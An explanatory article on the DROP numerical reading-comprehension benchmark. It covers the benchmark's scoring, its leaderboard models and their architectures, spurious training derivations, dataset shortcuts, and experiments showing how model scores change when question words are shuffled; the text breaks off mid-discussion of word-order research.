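# Numerical reasoning on the DROP benchmark: what happens to top-scoring models when passages and questions are changed

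## The DROP test, its scoring and its leaderboard

DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs) is a reading comprehension test for computer programs, with 96,567 English questions about passages from Wikipedia. Most questions require a program to add, subtract, count, sort or compare facts stated in the passage. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, presented the test at a computational linguistics conference, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI ran a public leaderboard where research groups could enter their programs. The first programs did badly, but two years later the best programs scored close to humans. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, asked whether these programs had learned to reason about numbers or had found another way to get the right answers.

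### Why researchers built another reading test

A reading comprehension test pairs a passage with questions about it. Researchers train a model on thousands of questions and their answers, then test it on new questions. In the late 2010s the best-known test of this kind was SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, with more than 100,000 questions. Every answer in its first version is a span, a stretch of text that the model can copy from the passage.

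Models quickly caught up with people on SQuAD and on SQuAD 2.0, a later version that adds questions that cannot be answered from the passage. On Stanford University's SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard, humans score 89.452 out of 100 and the leading model of June 2021 scores 93.214.

Dua and colleagues did not conclude that the models could read, and pointed to a large body of work on how brittle the systems were. In 2017, for example, Robin Jia and Percy Liang fooled SQuAD models by adding a single misleading sentence to the end of the passage. Dua and colleagues also named two shortcuts that earlier tests had left open, paraphrase and entity typing. If a question asks who founded a certain town, a model can find the sentence that most resembles the question (paraphrase) and copy a person's name from it (entity typing), while understanding very little else. DROP is based on the idea of asking questions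 that can't be answered by copying, such as how many years passed between the town's founding and its first census, since the passage probably doesn't state that number.

### Passages, questions and splits

Dua and colleagues gathered about 7,000 passages from Wikipedia, choosing kinds of text that are full of numbers: summaries of American football games, accounts of wars and other historical events, and census descriptions of towns and counties. Al-Negheimish and colleagues sorted the numerical questions in one part of DROP into four equal groups by how many numbers the passage contained, and the dividing lines fell at 12, 18 and 23. For about half of these questions, the passage contains at least 19 numbers, which can be paired in at least 171 ways, so a model that picked two at random would be unlikely to answer a subtraction question correctly.

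Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote the questions and answers. BiDAF, a standard model for SQuAD-style tests, tried each question as the worker wrote it, and the worker could submit only questions that BiDAF got wrong.

This filter was weaker than it sounds. BiDAF can only copy a span from the passage and cannot produce a number that is absent from it, so almost any subtraction question would pass, however formulaic. The filter did screen out some questions whose answers were spans, but only those with patterns BiDAF could already exploit. A stronger model later trained on DROP's own questions could learn regularities that no one had screened for.

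Dua and colleagues then divided the questions into three parts: 77,409 for training, 9,536 for development (the part researchers use to check their models while building them) and 9,622 for the final test. The data page for the Allen Institute for AI's *Discrete Reasoning Over the content of Paragraphs (DROP)* lists 6,700 paragraphs, or about 14 questions per paragraph. All questions about a passage are in the same part, so a model can't train on some questions about a football game and be tested on the rest. But it can still train on hundreds of other football games that Wikipedia's editors described in much the same words.

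### Two questions worked through

In one DROP passage, a painting from 1981 sold for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million. The question asks how many dollars more than the estimate the painting brought. A reader has to find the sale price, match it with the estimate, recognize that the question calls for subtraction, and calculate 16.3 − 12 = 4.3 million. The reference answer is 4300000, which appears nowhere in the passage.

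*OPERA* (Zhou, Bao and colleagues, 2022) discusses a comparison question, which asks which of the things named is larger, earlier, longer and so on. The passage says that a football executive named Wolf worked for the Oakland Raiders in two periods, 1963–1974 and 1979–1989, and the question asks which was longer. The first lasted 1974 − 1963 = 11 years and the second 1989 − 1979 = 10 years, so the answer is 1963–1974. This takes two subtractions and a comparison, arguably more reasoning than the painting question, and two of the leading models of the time got it wrong. But the question names both candidate answers, so a random guess between them would be right half the time. Because comparison questions can be hard to work out but easy to guess, they will matter a good deal in the experiments on missing passages.

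Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *NT5?!* that subtraction is the most common kind of reasoning in DROP, needed for 28.8% of questions. Selection, which means picking the right one of several things, is needed for 19.4%, comparison for 18.2%, counting for 16.5%, and addition and sorting for 11.7% each. The full list adds up to well over 100% because one question can require several skills. To say which kicker made the most field goals, for instance, a reader counts each kicker's goals and then ranks the totals. Zhou and colleagues report that 60.69% of the answers are numbers, 37.72% are spans and 1.59% are dates.

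### How the scoring works

Exact match (EM), one of DROP's two scores, is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer after simple normalisation, such as removing "the" and "a". It gives no partial credit.

F1, the main score, does. It treats the model's answer and the reference answer as two bags of words and counts the words they share. Precision (P) is the share of the model's words that are also in the reference answer, and recall (R) is the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced. The score for the question is then

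F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the reference answer is "John Kasay" and the model answers "Kasay". The model's one word is correct, so P = 1. It gave one of the two words in the reference answer, so R = 0.5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67, while EM is 0. The overall F1 is the average over all questions, multiplied by 100.

DROP's scoring formula gives an answer 0 if its number doesn't match the reference answer's, even if the other words do. For example, if the reference answer is "44-yard field goal" and the model answers "39-yard field goal", three of the four words match. The ordinary formula would award 0.75, but DROP's version awards 0. This is a sensible rule for a test of numerical reasoning, since the three matching words don't help someone who wanted to know the distance.

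*Question Directed Graph Attention Network for Numerical Reasoning over Text* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports results for its model QDGAT on the development questions that show the effect of these rules. QDGAT scored 86.00 EM and 86.23 F1 on number answers, but 84.05 EM and 88.53 F1 on spans, so nearly all partial credit goes to answers made of words. On dates it scored only 60.27 EM and 67.48 F1. This weakness barely affects the overall average, because dates are so rare in DROP that a perfect score on them would have raised QDGAT's overall F1 by only about half a point.

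Two people can answer the same question correctly in different words, so Dua and colleagues collected answers from several annotators for the development and test questions. The official score compares the model's answer with each of these and keeps the best match, a rule that affects every comparison between studies. If a second annotator had written just "Kasay", the model above would get full marks on both scores.

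Al-Negheimish and colleagues instead accepted only the main annotator's answer, so that they could track clearly how a model's output changed when they changed its input. This stricter scoring lowers results by several points. On the development questions, the model MTMSN has an F1 of 80.54 in Zhou and colleagues' table and 74.95 in Al-Negheimish and colleagues' table, while NeRd has 81.85 and 77.24. Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran copies of both models that the models' creators had trained, so most of the difference presumably comes from the scoring. Comparing their figures for altered questions with leaderboard scores, rather than with their own figures for the original questions, would therefore exaggerate the effect of the alterations.

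### The hidden test and the climb up the leaderboard

The Allen Institute for AI kept the answers to the test questions secret. To get a test score, a research group had to use the institute's website, which compared the model's answers with the secret ones and returned the overall result. This made it hard to tune a model to the test, but outsiders also learned little about where a model went wrong. *A Neural-Symbolic Approach to Natural Language Understanding* (2022) notes that results from the site come without a breakdown.

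 For that reason the experiments in the following sections mostly use the development questions, whose answers are public.

Early scores on DROP were low. Chen and colleagues list three systems that translate questions into formal queries, and none scored above 11.45 F1 on the hidden test. BiDAF, after training on DROP, reached 27.49. BERT, a general-purpose text model from Google, was the best of the existing methods in 2019, with 32.70. Dua and colleagues' own model, NAQANet, could do simple arithmetic as well as copy text. It reached 47.01, and scores rose quickly after that.

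| Model | Date | Test EM | Test F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2019 | 29.45 | 32.70 | Chen and colleagues |
| NAQANet | 2019 | 44.07 | 47.01 | Chen and colleagues |
| NumNet | 2019 | 64.56 | 67.97 | Chen and colleagues |
| MTMSN | 2019 | 75.88 | 79.99 | Zhou and colleagues |
| NeRd | 2020 | 78.33 | 81.71 | Zhou and colleagues |
| NumNet+ | by 2020 | 81.52 | 84.84 | Chen and colleagues |
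| QDGAT (three models combined) | 2020 | 85.46 | 88.38 | Chen and colleagues |
| QDGAT with ALBERT | by 2021 | 87.04 | 90.10 | Yang and colleagues |
| OPERA (seven models combined) | 2022 | 86.26 | 89.12 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Humans | 2019 | 94.09 | 96.42 | Chen and colleagues |

NumNet+ is the highest-scoring model that Al-Negheimish and colleagues were able to test. It scored almost 17 points higher than NumNet. The main changes were that it was built on a large pretrained text model and could give several spans as an answer, so the gain probably doesn't reflect progress in arithmetic alone.

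Other entries scored higher. In spring 2021, Yang and colleagues called the version of QDGAT built on the text model ALBERT the state of the art, at 90.10. Al-Negheimish and colleagues mention leaderboard models with F1 scores at human parity but don't name them or give their scores, and the models' creators had not released them. They judged from published descriptions that these models were markedly similar to the ones they tested, and expected their findings to carry over. That is plausible, but it is a guess, because nobody outside the teams that built the models had run the experiments on them.

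"Human parity" is also a generous description of the scores in the table. NumNet+ fell 15.16 points short of a perfect F1, more than four times the human shortfall of 3.58 points. Even QDGAT with ALBERT had nearly three times the human shortfall. These models were close to humans only in comparison with where the field had stood in 2019.

The leaderboard has since closed. The Allen Institute for AI announced that it would archive its leaderboard site in mid-May 2025, keeping past results on display but taking no new submissions. DROP has also been used to test large language models, including on Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, where most of the first scores were so low that the organisers looked for a fault.

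### Where the human score comes from

The human score of 96.42 comes from Dua and colleagues, who answered 560 of the test questions themselves and graded the answers with the official scoring rules. They were experts who had designed the test and knew what its questions were meant to measure, so ordinary readers might well have scored lower.

The human sample is also only about 6% of the test. If its 560 questions were drawn at random, the usual margin of error on the human EM of 94.09 would be about two points either way. That is too small to close the gap to any model in the table, but if a future model scored one point above or below the human EM, the difference would be little evidence that it was better or worse than humans.

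### What a high score leaves open

A DROP score records only whether the answers were right. A person who scores 96 does so by reading the passage, finding the relevant numbers and doing the sums. A model that scores 85 or 90 may have found its answers in other ways, so it is unclear whether a score near the human one shows reasoning about numbers.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues suspected that it did not, and that the models had picked up on spurious patterns, which are regularities in a dataset that predict the right answer without the reasoning the question was meant to require. One of their examples is a question that asks whether a town has more households or more people. A household has at least one person in it and usually more, so "people" is a safe answer for practically any town in the census. A model can get this right without using the figures in the passage, and its answer still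 counts on the leaderboard as a correct numerical comparison.

The score alone can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same correct answers on the original questions. They predict different answers when someone alters the questions. A perturbation is a deliberate change to a test passage or question, made to see how a model's answer responds. For example, if the town's passage is replaced with one about a football game, a model that was comparing the two census figures can no longer do so, but a model that had learned to say "people" will still say it.

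## How the leading models worked and what shortcuts the data offered

Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested six DROP-specific models, meaning models trained on DROP's own questions, usually with parts built for its types of answer. Four of the six share the design of NAQANet, which chooses among a few ways to answer. This design makes no mistakes in addition, but it can reach a right answer without the steps a reader would take. DROP's training questions do little to prevent this because they come with answers but no working.

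### NAQANet step by step

NAQANet builds on QANet, a neural network for SQuAD-style tests. QANet turns each word of the passage into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word, its neighbours and the question. NAQANet takes a weighted average of these vectors to get a vector h that summarises the passage, and makes a similar vector q for the question.

The formulas for the remaining steps are in *DROP*. The model first picks one of four answer types: text copied from the passage, text copied from the question, a count, or a sum. The probabilities of the four types are

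p(type) = softmax(FFN([h, q])).

FFN stands for feed-forward network, here a small two-layer network that gives each option a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. An option with score s gets a probability of e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the options. The model uses the most likely type and ignores the other three.

For a text answer, the model picks a first word and a last word and copies everything from one to the other. For a count, it computes

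p(count) = softmax(FFN(h)),

where the options are the ten whole numbers from 0 to 9. This is classification, the same kind of operation as sorting e-mails into ten folders. For a sum, the model gives every number in the passage a plus, a minus or a zero, using

p(sign of number i) = softmax(FFN(nᵢ)),

where nᵢ is the vector for the i-th number. Ordinary computer code then adds up the signed numbers.

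One question that NAQANet got wrong requires comparing numbers and then counting. The passage gives the population of Skopje by ethnic group: 338,358 Macedonians, 14,298 Serbs, 8,595 Turks, 7,585 Bosniaks and 2,557 Vlachs. The question asks how many ethnicities had fewer than 10,000 people. The correct answer is 3 (Turks, Bosniaks and Vlachs), but NAQANet answered 2.

The model probably answered "2" by picking "count" as the answer type and then giving 2 the highest of ten scores. Suppose the score for 2 was 3 and the other nine scores were all 1. Since e^3 is about 20.1 and e^1 is about 2.7, 2 gets 20.1 / (20.1 + 9 × 2.7), or about 45%, and each of the others gets about 6%, so the model outputs "2". It has no step in which it lists the groups, compares them with 10,000 or adds one for each group that qualifies.

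If the question had been about groups with fewer than 8,000 people, the correct answer would have been 2, for the Bosniaks and the Vlachs, and the same output would have earned full marks. In another listed error, a player called Smith tore a muscle in practice, and the question is how many quarters he played. The correct answer is 0, but NAQANet again output 2.

NAQANet could still, in principle, count the matching items while it builds the vector h, and the ten-way choice would then only read off the result. But the design doesn't require it to count, and the output looks the same either way.

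If a question asked how many more Turks than Vlachs lived in Skopje, the model would need to assign a plus to 8,595, a minus to 2,557 and a zero to every other number, and the code would return 6,038. The code always does the arithmetic correctly, so all the mistakes are in the choice of numbers and signs. For example, one passage describes a battle in 1683 as the start of a 15-year war, and the question asks when the war ended. The answer is 1683 + 15 = 1698, but NAQANet answered 1668, which is 1683 − 15. It seems to have chosen the right numbers but subtracted them, perhaps because subtraction is much more common in DROP than addition, though a single error isn't enough to establish the reason.

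Most of NAQANet's gain over QANet came from the part that computes sums. On the development questions, Dua and colleagues report an F1 of 30.44 for plain QANet, 33.92 with only the counting part added, 45.71 with only the sums part added, and 49.24 for the complete model. BERT, which could only copy text, got 14.5% of the number questions exactly right, against 44.0% for NAQANet. BERT did better on single-span answers, with 64.6% against 58.2%.

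### What the later models changed

NAQANet scored 49.24 on the development questions and MTMSN scored 80.54, but more than half of that gain came with a better encoder, the part of a model that turns words into vectors. *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2019) compared MTMSN with NABERT, a simpler model that used the same BERT encoder and scored 67.35. NABERT therefore scored about 18 points higher than NAQANet, and MTMSN scored about 13 points higher than NABERT.

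Those 13 points came from additions to the ways the model can produce an answer. One lets it subtract a number in the passage from 100, so it can work out what percentage of a town was not German when the passage says that 22.5% was. Another lets it give several spans as an answer. A third changes how it builds sums. NAQANet chooses the sign of each number separately, so it can give a minus to every number it uses and arrive at a large negative result. MTMSN generates several likely sums and scores each one as a whole before choosing. MTMSN still counts by picking a digit.

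Ran, Lin and colleagues (2019) tried to build number comparison into their model, NumNet. They pointed out that NAQANet treats numbers as ordinary words until the last step, so it may struggle to learn that 49 is more than 47. NumNet draws a graph with a point for every number in the passage and the question. One kind of arrow runs from each number to every smaller one, and a second kind marks "lower or equal". The network then updates the vector for each number with a weighted average of the vectors of the numbers that point to it. Repeating the update several times lets it combine comparisons, which is necessary for finding the second-longest field goal in a game.

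In the Skopje question, this graph would have an arrow from 14,298 to the question's 10,000, and arrows from 10,000 to 8,595, 7,585 and 2,557. These arrows cover every comparison the question needs. But Ran and colleagues kept NAQANet's output parts, so the network still answers by choosing among ten digits, and it may not learn to base that choice on the arrows. NumNet+ keeps this graph and uses a stronger encoder, RoBERTa.

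TASE, which also uses RoBERTa, kept the same arithmetic but improved the copying. In *A Simple and Effective Model for Answering Multi-span Questions*, Segal, Efrat and colleagues (2019) had the model label every word of the text as inside or outside the answer, so that it could pick out several separate spans, such as two presidents named in different sentences. A version that could copy only one span got none of the multi-span development questions exactly right, while the best version with labels got 58.5%. By 15 September 2020, all of the top ten models on the DROP leaderboard included this labeling component, so some of the progress on this numerical reasoning test came from better copying of text.

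Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020), in *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, objected to limiting models to a fixed set of operations. A model that counts only to 9 and adds only two or three numbers can't learn to do more unless someone redesigns it. It also can't use a sum to find a text answer, because it does arithmetic only in its final step. It might answer how many total yards a quarterback threw for touchdowns, but not who threw for 45 total yards, which requires working out the total first.

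GenBERT, the model built by Geva and colleagues, has no separate components for counting or for assigning plus and minus signs to numbers. It either copies a span of text or writes its answer one digit at a time. After training on DROP alone, it reached an F1 of only 49.3 on the development questions, so it learned little arithmetic from DROP by itself. Geva and colleagues then trained it on two kinds of practice material before DROP. The first was a million bare calculations, such as 517.4 − 17484 − 10071.75 + 1013.21, and the second was 2.5 million questions about short texts that a program generated from 12 sentence patterns. In one of these texts, a commander recruits 1,949 Polish families and a householder recruits 1,996 Japanese families, and the question asks how many more Japanese families there were. With both kinds of practice, GenBERT reached 72.3, about level with the version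 of MTMSN that used an encoder of the same size (72.8).

GenBERT has to produce the digits itself, so it looks like the strongest case for real arithmetic among the six models. But *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (2021) notes that its practice texts covered football and history, as DROP does, with similar vocabulary, the same operations and numbers of similar length.

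Geva and colleagues also tested DROP-trained models on three sets of short arithmetic word problems, 1,021 in all, that needed only addition and subtraction. GenBERT got between 22% and 29% of each set right, and the smaller MTMSN got between 28% and 33%. Every model failed completely on problems that combined more than three numbers. The word problems were written in a different style from DROP, which may explain part of the drop in performance, but the arithmetic was no harder than DROP's, and a model that had learned to add and subtract in general should have done much better.

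NeRd (Neural Symbolic Reader) writes a small program and runs it. In *Neural Symbolic Reader*, Chen, Liang and colleagues combined an encoder such as BERT with a second network that writes the program one piece at a time. To count, NeRd marks the relevant stretches of text and applies a "count" operation to them. For the Skopje question, a correct program would mark the Turks, the Bosniaks and the Vlachs and return 3. Because it marks what it counts, NeRd is the only one of the six models whose counts a person can check against the text.

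| Model | Encoder | How it counts | How it adds and subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | QANet | Picks a digit from 0 to 9 | Gives each number a sign |
| MTMSN | BERT (large) | Picks a digit from 0 to 9 | Gives each number a sign, then compares whole sums |
| NumNet+ | RoBERTa (large) | Picks a digit from 0 to 9 | Gives each number a sign, after linking the numbers by size |
| TASE | RoBERTa (large) | Picks a digit from 0 to 9 | Gives each number a sign |
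| GenBERT | BERT (base) | Writes the answer digit by digit | Writes the answer digit by digit |
| NeRd | BERT (large) | Marks items in the text and counts them | Writes a program and runs it |

### Training from answers alone

DROP's training data gives the answer to a question, such as 7, but not whether that 7 is a count, a difference or a number in the passage. *A Neural-Symbolic Approach to Natural Language Understanding* used programs that people wrote for 32,011 training questions, fewer than half of the total, because covering them all would have cost too much. In *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019) used rules of thumb to supply programs and intermediate results for a limited number of questions, and found that their model needed this help to learn well.

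NAQANet and the models closest to it rely on a search instead. For each training question, the search lists every derivation within the model's reach that produces the reference answer, where a derivation is one particular way of getting there, such as copying a certain span or subtracting one number from another. Training then adjusts the network to increase

log Σ p(z | passage, question),

where the sum runs over all the derivations z that give the right answer. The formula makes no distinction between a derivation that fits the question and one that gives the right answer by coincidence, which researchers call spurious.

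Consider a short made-up passage:

> The Bears led 10–3 at half-time. Jones kicked a 24-yard field goal in the third quarter, and with 7 minutes left Smith kicked one from 31 yards.

The question is how many yards longer Smith's field goal was than Jones's. The answer is 7, which is 31 − 24. But a model can also get 7 by subtracting 3 from 10, copying a 7 from the passage, or choosing 7 from the ten options for a count. NAQANet's search would find all four derivations. MTMSN's search covers sums and differences of up to three numbers, so it would also find a fifth, 24 − 10 − 7.

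Suppose that early in training NAQANet assigns a probability of 0.20 to copying the 7, 0.10 to 10 − 3, and 0.05 each to the count and to 31 − 24, for a total of 0.40. Training pushes up each derivation in proportion to its share of that total, so copying gets half of the push and the correct subtraction, 31 − 24, gets an eighth. The formula reaches its maximum whenever the four probabilities add up to 1, even if copying has a probability of 1 and the other three have 0.

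The same problem affects text answers. One DROP passage says that Barack Obama won a county with 48.4% of the vote in 2012 and with 50.5% in 2008, and the question asks who received over 50%. Segal and colleagues point out that the first mention of Obama doesn't answer the question. Training on the answer alone can still reward TASE for picking that mention.

Most coincidences of this kind should do limited harm. Subtracting the half-time scores gives the right answer for the Bears, but it will fail on the next question about field goals, while subtracting the lengths of the kicks will keep working. Over tens of thousands of questions, training should therefore favor the sound method. The danger is greater when a wrong method repeatedly gives the right answer, and the training formula cannot distinguish such a method from a good one.

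Dua and colleagues checked how often spurious derivations occur for a semantic parser, one of the low-scoring early systems that turn questions into formal queries. The system first turned each passage into a table, then searched for queries that gave the right answer. In a sample of 60 questions, only 8 had a query that matched the question's meaning, so the parser had no correct example to learn from for the other 52.

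That result is weak evidence about the six models above. The parser struggled largely because of its tables. In a sample of 60 questions, only about a quarter of the tables contained the information needed for an answer. NAQANet and its successors work directly from the passage, so the correct subtraction is usually among their candidates.

In *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem*, Shao, Shang and colleagues (2021) studied a model much closer to those on the leaderboard, a version of NeRd with a smaller encoder. They found an average of 5.1 candidate derivations per training question, with a median of 2. Many questions therefore had few alternatives to the correct derivation, while some had a great many.

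Shao and colleagues compared several ways of learning from these candidates. With the formula above, which adds up all the derivations, the model reached an F1 of 55.58 on questions with number answers. It reached 68.70 when it trained only on the derivation it currently rated most likely, and 69.39 when it also skipped questions it wasn't confident about. *Neural Symbolic Reader*, Google's patent application for NeRd (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2022), describes this last method as a filter for programs that reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. Spurious derivations can evidently lower a score as well as inflate it, so researchers had a reason to remove them.

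Shao and colleagues' own method adds a second network to reconstruct the question from the derivation. In the football example, 31 − 24 refers to two field goals and 10 − 3 refers to a half-time score, so the question is much easier to reconstruct from 31 − 24, and the model trains on that derivation. This raised the F1 on number answers to 70.27.

They then read the derivations for 50 questions that their model had answered correctly, and 46 of the derivations (92%) were also correct. This is good evidence that such models don't get most of their right answers by coincidence. But the model they checked was trained with the new method, while the original NeRd used the older filter.

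Shao and colleagues also looked at 50 other questions that the model answered correctly under all three training methods but with different derivations. Their own method gave the correct derivation in 58% of these cases, the older filter in 30%, and training on the most likely derivation in 10%. These questions were chosen because the methods disagreed, so the percentages don't apply to correct answers in general. The difference barely showed in the overall F1 score, which was 72.92 for the new method and 72.35 for the older filter.

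Some correct derivations were missing from the candidates. For sorting questions with numeric answers, the ready-made lists that Shao and colleagues used never included derivations with more than two numbers. When a question required all four of a kicker's field goals, NeRd found only two under either the new method or the older filter. A model that compares only two of the four kicks will still name the longest one about half the time.

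### Regularities in the questions and passages

DROP has several regularities that can let a wrong method repeatedly produce right answers. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), several of whom had helped create DROP, listed some of these regularities in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, where they edited DROP questions so that the answers changed.

The most common answer to questions that begin with "How many" is 2. Training a model that counts by picking a digit will therefore raise its score for 2 in general, and the model will tend to answer 2 when the passage doesn't clearly indicate a count. NAQANet's answers about Skopje and the injured player fit this pattern, although two errors are only an illustration.

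When a DROP question is about the order of events, the passage usually describes those events in the order they happened. One question asks whether Charles, a sixteenth-century king, travelled first to Castile or to Barcelona. The passage describes his voyage to Castile in 1517 and then his journey to Barcelona in May 1518. A model can answer correctly by choosing the place mentioned first, without using the dates.

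Al-Negheimish and colleagues note that passages on the same kind of subject also share much of their structure. Hu and colleagues quote a census passage that begins with counts of 218,590 people and 79,667 households, with a question about how many more people there were than households. The answer, 138,923, is the first figure minus the second. If other census passages list the two figures in the same order, a model can learn to subtract the second from the first without learning which one counts people and which counts households.

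This shortcut would pass the check that Shao and colleagues made. A person inspecting the derivation 218,590 − 79,667 would mark it as correct, because a careful reader would write the same one. Only a passage that gave the number of households first would show whether the model had matched the numbers with the words.

Finally, Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that the same five answers are the most common in both the training and development questions, and that they cover almost 20% of the data. A model that learns to favor these answers in training will therefore find them common in the test too.

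These patterns are easy to miss because the wording of the questions is quite varied. Dua and colleagues counted about 30,000 different words in the training set's questions, and found that only 4% of those with text answers began with the most common opening, "Which team scored". But questions with varied wording can still have a narrow range of answers, since there are many ways to ask a question whose answer is 2.

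Some of the patterns reflect real regularities rather than mistakes by the people who wrote the test. Historians tend to tell events in order, and towns have more people than households. Human readers use such expectations too, but good readers drop them when the text contradicts them. DROP's questions seldom test whether a model can do the same.

### What the 2019 checks could detect

Tests written by crowd workers often contain spurious patterns, so Dua and colleagues looked for them in DROP before releasing it. They trained QANet on DROP with the passage blanked out, and again with the question blanked out. The first model would do well if the question alone were enough to predict the answer, but it reached an F1 of only 8.07 on the development questions. The model that saw only the passage reached 2.27. Dua and colleagues wrote that the low scores were "hopefully attesting to relatively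 small biases in DROP".

The scores of the question-only and passage-only models show that few answers can be copied from the question and that a passage alone reveals almost nothing about the answer. But these models could only copy text, so the question-only model could not output "2" unless the question contained a 2. Most of DROP's answers are numbers, and for most of these the check could not have detected even a large bias.

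A third check, meant to measure how varied the answers were, had a similar limitation. For each question word, it predicted the three most common text answers together, such as "quarter", "end" and "October" for "when" questions. It got 0.09% of the development questions exactly right. But if five answers cover almost 20% of the data, the most common one must cover close to 4% or more, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored roughly forty times higher.

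The question-only F1 of 8.07 is less reassuring than it looks, because it is about a quarter of the 30.44 that the same QANet model scored with both passage and question. Much of it may come from guessing on comparison questions. Al-Negheimish and colleagues counted 998 of these, about a tenth of the development questions. Random guessing would get about half of them right, or 5% of all the questions, close to the 4.28% that the question-only model got exactly right.

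QANet was also a weak model by later standards. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on a large amount of text, might still learn patterns from DROP's training questions that QANet did not.

Even with a strong model that could output numbers, the checks would have missed shortcuts that need both the question and the passage, because each check blanked out one of them. Many of DROP's regularities are of this kind. To apply the rule about the order of events, for example, a model has to take the names of two events from the question and see which comes up first in the passage.

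Suppose the earlier event comes first in the passage in 90 of 100 such questions, and the questions name the two events in random order. A model without the passage could only guess and would get about 50 right. A model without the question could not identify which events to compare and would get almost none right. A model with both could get 90 right by choosing the event mentioned first in the passage, without comparing any dates. Removing the passage or the question would give the same results if the model with both inputs did compare the dates.

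Gardner and colleagues say that tests of this sort can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, and cite a 2019 paper by Shi Feng and colleagues on the misleading failures of models that see only part of the input. To test whether a model follows the rule about event order, someone would have to rewrite a passage so that it mentions the later event first, without changing the dates.

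## Questions with their words scrambled or cut off

Dua and colleagues looked for shortcuts by removing the question entirely. Al-Negheimish and colleagues instead shuffled the words of each question or kept only the first few, left the passage unchanged, and counted how many answers were still right. They expected a model that relies on understanding the question to do little better than random guessing once the question stopped making sense.

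### The questions and the random baselines

They ran these tests on 6,848 questions from DROP's development set, which they call numset. It contains all 5,850 questions whose answer is a number, plus 998 comparison questions found by searching for comparative adjectives and adverbs. Few of these answers can earn partial credit, so EM and F1 are close. NumNet+ scores 79.15 EM and 79.80 F1 on the original questions. As before, only the main annotator's answer counts as right.

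Besides the six DROP-specific models, they tested a bag-of-words model, a simple statistical classifier that looks at which words occur and largely ignores their order. It reached an F1 of 10.77. They also calculated scores for random guessing. Taking the difference between two random numbers from the passage gave the right answer 1.8% of the time. Drawing an answer at random, in proportion to how often it occurs in the training data, gave 2.46%.

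These baselines are low because neither guesser uses the question. Answering only the comparison questions, by coin toss, would score about 7% on numset, so a single-digit score is little evidence of understanding.

### Scrambling the question

The shuffling method comes from *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020). It cuts a sentence into blocks of one, two or three neighbouring words and shuffles the blocks. The example question in the 2021 study begins "How many years did it take for the population" and ends "to decrease to about 1100 from 10000". With three-word blocks, phrases such as "How many years" and "for the population" stay intact but move to the wrong places. When single words are shuffled, the question starts "10000 for from years to decrease it population".

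Al-Negheimish and colleagues repeated each test with five different random orders, and the scores varied by less than one point. The table gives the F1 scores on numset.

| Model | Original | Three-word blocks | Two-word blocks | Single words | Single words as % of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 10.77 | 10.10 | 10.11 | 10.21 | 95% |
| NAQANet | 45.65 | 41.86 | 39.14 | 37.17 | 81% |
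| MTMSN | 78.01 | 72.90 | 66.91 | 50.00 | 64% |
| NeRd | 79.02 | 74.36 | 70.55 | 61.09 | 77% |
| GenBERT | 73.25 | 69.04 | 66.00 | 55.80 | 76% |
| TASE | 79.22 | 71.79 | 62.90 | 34.42 | 43% |
| NumNet+ | 79.80 | 73.77 | 65.53 | 45.57 | 57% |

Every model kept at least 90% of its score when the question was shuffled in three-word blocks. When single words were shuffled, NeRd kept 77% of its score and NumNet+ kept 57%. Al-Negheimish and colleagues write that the models still score above 35% on fully shuffled questions, although TASE scored slightly lower, at 34.42%.

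The last column compares two averages. It isn't exactly the percentage of right answers that stayed right, because shuffling a question can also turn a wrong answer into a right one.

The four best models had scored within two points of each other on the original questions. After the single-word shuffle they were almost 27 points apart, and TASE had dropped below NAQANet, the oldest and weakest of the six. Al-Negheimish and colleagues noticed that TASE and NumNet+, the two models built on RoBERTa, lost the most. But two models are a small sample, and MTMSN, which uses BERT, was closer to NumNet+ than to NeRd in the share of its score it kept.

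NeRd still got about 60% of the fully shuffled questions exactly right, which can't be luck, so the models were clearly using information in the scrambled questions. How to interpret the results depends on whether a good reader could have got the same information.

### What the words give away without their order

A shuffled question still has all its words. In the population example, a reader who sees "years", "population", "decrease", "1100" and "10000" can probably work out the question, and can tell from "decrease" that the larger figure came first. Even a reader who swapped the two figures would often get the same answer, since the number of years between two dates doesn't depend on which one the question mentions first.

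Many DROP questions can be answered without knowing the original word order. If a question asks how many more people than households a town has, a reader can rule out the reversed reading because it would give a negative number. If it asks which of two periods was longer, the order of the periods doesn't matter.

For other questions, word order is essential. Suppose a town grew from 1100 people to 10000 and later shrank back to 1100, and a question asks how long it took to go from 10000 to 1100. With its words shuffled, the question could just as well be about the growth. Or suppose a question asks how many yards longer Smith's longest field goal was than Jones's shortest. After shuffling, a reader can't tell which adjective belongs to which player. A model that still got most such questions right would have to be relying on something other than their meaning.

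Al-Negheimish and colleagues did not separate the two sorts of question, so NeRd's 61.09 covers both. All six models did worse as the blocks got shorter, which shows that they made some use of word order.

Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, measured how well the words in a sentence determine their order. They trained a model to unscramble sentences and tested it on two sets of 1,000 sentences. The model restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only Sam can do the throwing, and 50.6%, about chance, of sentences like "Sam beats John", where either man could be the winner.

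They then gave each sentence in several language tests a score for how easily it could be recovered:

log₂ [ q(original | scrambled) / p(original) ].

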